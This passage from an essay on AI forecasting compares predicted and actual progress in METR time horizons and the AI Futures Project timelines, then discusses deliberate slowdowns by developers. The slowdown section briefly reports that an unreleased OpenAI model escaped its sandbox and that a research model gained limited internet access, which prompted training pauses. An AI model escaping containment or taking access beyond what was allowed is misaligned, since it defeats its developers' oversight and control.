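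The argument works well against a sudden broad jump that comes directly from training on checkable tasks. It is weaker against the scenario that matters most to the AI Futures Project, in which laboratories train the skills of AI research one by one and then use automated researchers to work out how to make models learn on the job. That would require far fewer training environments than covering the whole economy. The main question is therefore whether AI research itself depends on learning from experience. A months-long project that builds on its own failures probably does, but writing and testing a well-described experiment may not.

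### Forecasts that have come due

The forecasts of the fastest progress in 2025 were mostly wrong. Developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several pretraining runs much larger than GPT-4's, but the leap that ryan_greenblatt had thought scaled-up reinforcement learning could produce did not come. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also overestimated how quickly time horizons would grow.

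When the AI Futures Project later graded its own scenario, it found that progress had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue at the leading laboratories was 80% of the prediction, but the speed-up from using AI was only 17% of it. The average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak measures of whether AI is useful at work. Revenue has since overtaken the scenario. AI's contribution to the pace of research has too, based on METR's estimate, and Lifland and colleagues now put it five months ahead.

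Forecasts for 2026 instead underestimated progress, at least in software. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts much too conservative, though she warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The tasks of about a working week reported in November would match her 80th percentile of about 40 hours, if that report refers to a 50% success rate.

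| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt, early 2025 | A possible leap to an 8-hour horizon by about August 2025 | GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A 4-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025 | Mythos Preview reached it in early 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A median of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026 | Reports in November described week-long tasks |
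| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 |

The last two outcomes are less certain than the first two, since METR's newest measurements have wide error margins and the estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is partly a judgement. But the forecasts have erred in both directions. Someone who responded to the failed forecasts of 2025 by making every predicted date later would have done badly in 2026, and making every date earlier now could be the opposite mistake.

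The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. When it published *AI 2027*, its members mostly named 2027 or 2028 as the most likely year for AGI. By the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028, partly because newly tested models continued the fast trend of METR's revised series.

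Some of that change came from Kokotajlo's judgement about what such a coder would need. He reduced the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

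They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and assume the result keeps doubling. If AI makes an engineer 1.5 times as fast, the result is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, which means the engineer works five times as fast. This measure is closer to what they are forecasting, but it depends on productivity estimates, which are hard to get right.

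The clearest forecasting error on checkable work comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier forecast that models' 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify would be about four times as long as on METR's tests. It now estimates about 20 times and treats a factor well above 100 as plausible. On tasks drawn at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon seems to be a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. Together, these estimates imply that horizons within software differ by a factor of 40 to 60, depending largely on how easily someone can check the result.

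One forecaster's estimates cannot establish the exact size of that gap. But the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress and also expected gains to be much more even. Uneven progress also fits Naam's company data better than it fits a single time horizon for all software. A forecaster could be about right on when AI will complete a week-long software task and still predict ordinary office work far too early.

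Predictions that progress would stall have a mixed record too. The headlines of autumn 2024 were partly right about OpenAI's pretraining, but only for a time. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats OpenAI's new figures as confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still improves models. After METR's report, thezvi discussed people's revised forecasts, including that of Dwarkesh, who had expected little progress in the short term.

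Several forecasts of general AI will soon reach their target dates. In January 2025, Amodei expected powerful capabilities within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but criticises it for being imprecise and giving no intermediate predictions. The article describes the progress the forecast would require and concludes that it will probably fail. With weeks left before 2027, Anthropic's staff still describe AI as mainly assisting human researchers, so that doubt looks reasonable.

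### If developers slow down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and every other forecast here needs some assumption about one. A forecaster who gives SAR a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance to a slowdown large enough to prevent it, should give SAR 45% overall. The slowdowns of 2026 have been small by comparison. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A second pause followed in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. It lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) and ended on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).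 Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay is six weeks or more, and Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause (InfoCom, 2026, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*). Six weeks is less than half the time METR's time horizon takes to double.

A binding rule could matter more. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but called for laws that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. If a company produces such a model every five months, the wait would lengthen each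 cycle by at most 40% to 60%, and by less if older models could continue the research during the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

None of the proposed limits is in force. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying China could catch up, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Pachocki's common limits would apply until developers can monitor AI behaviour better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to them, and Kaplan has since argued against relying on loss alone.
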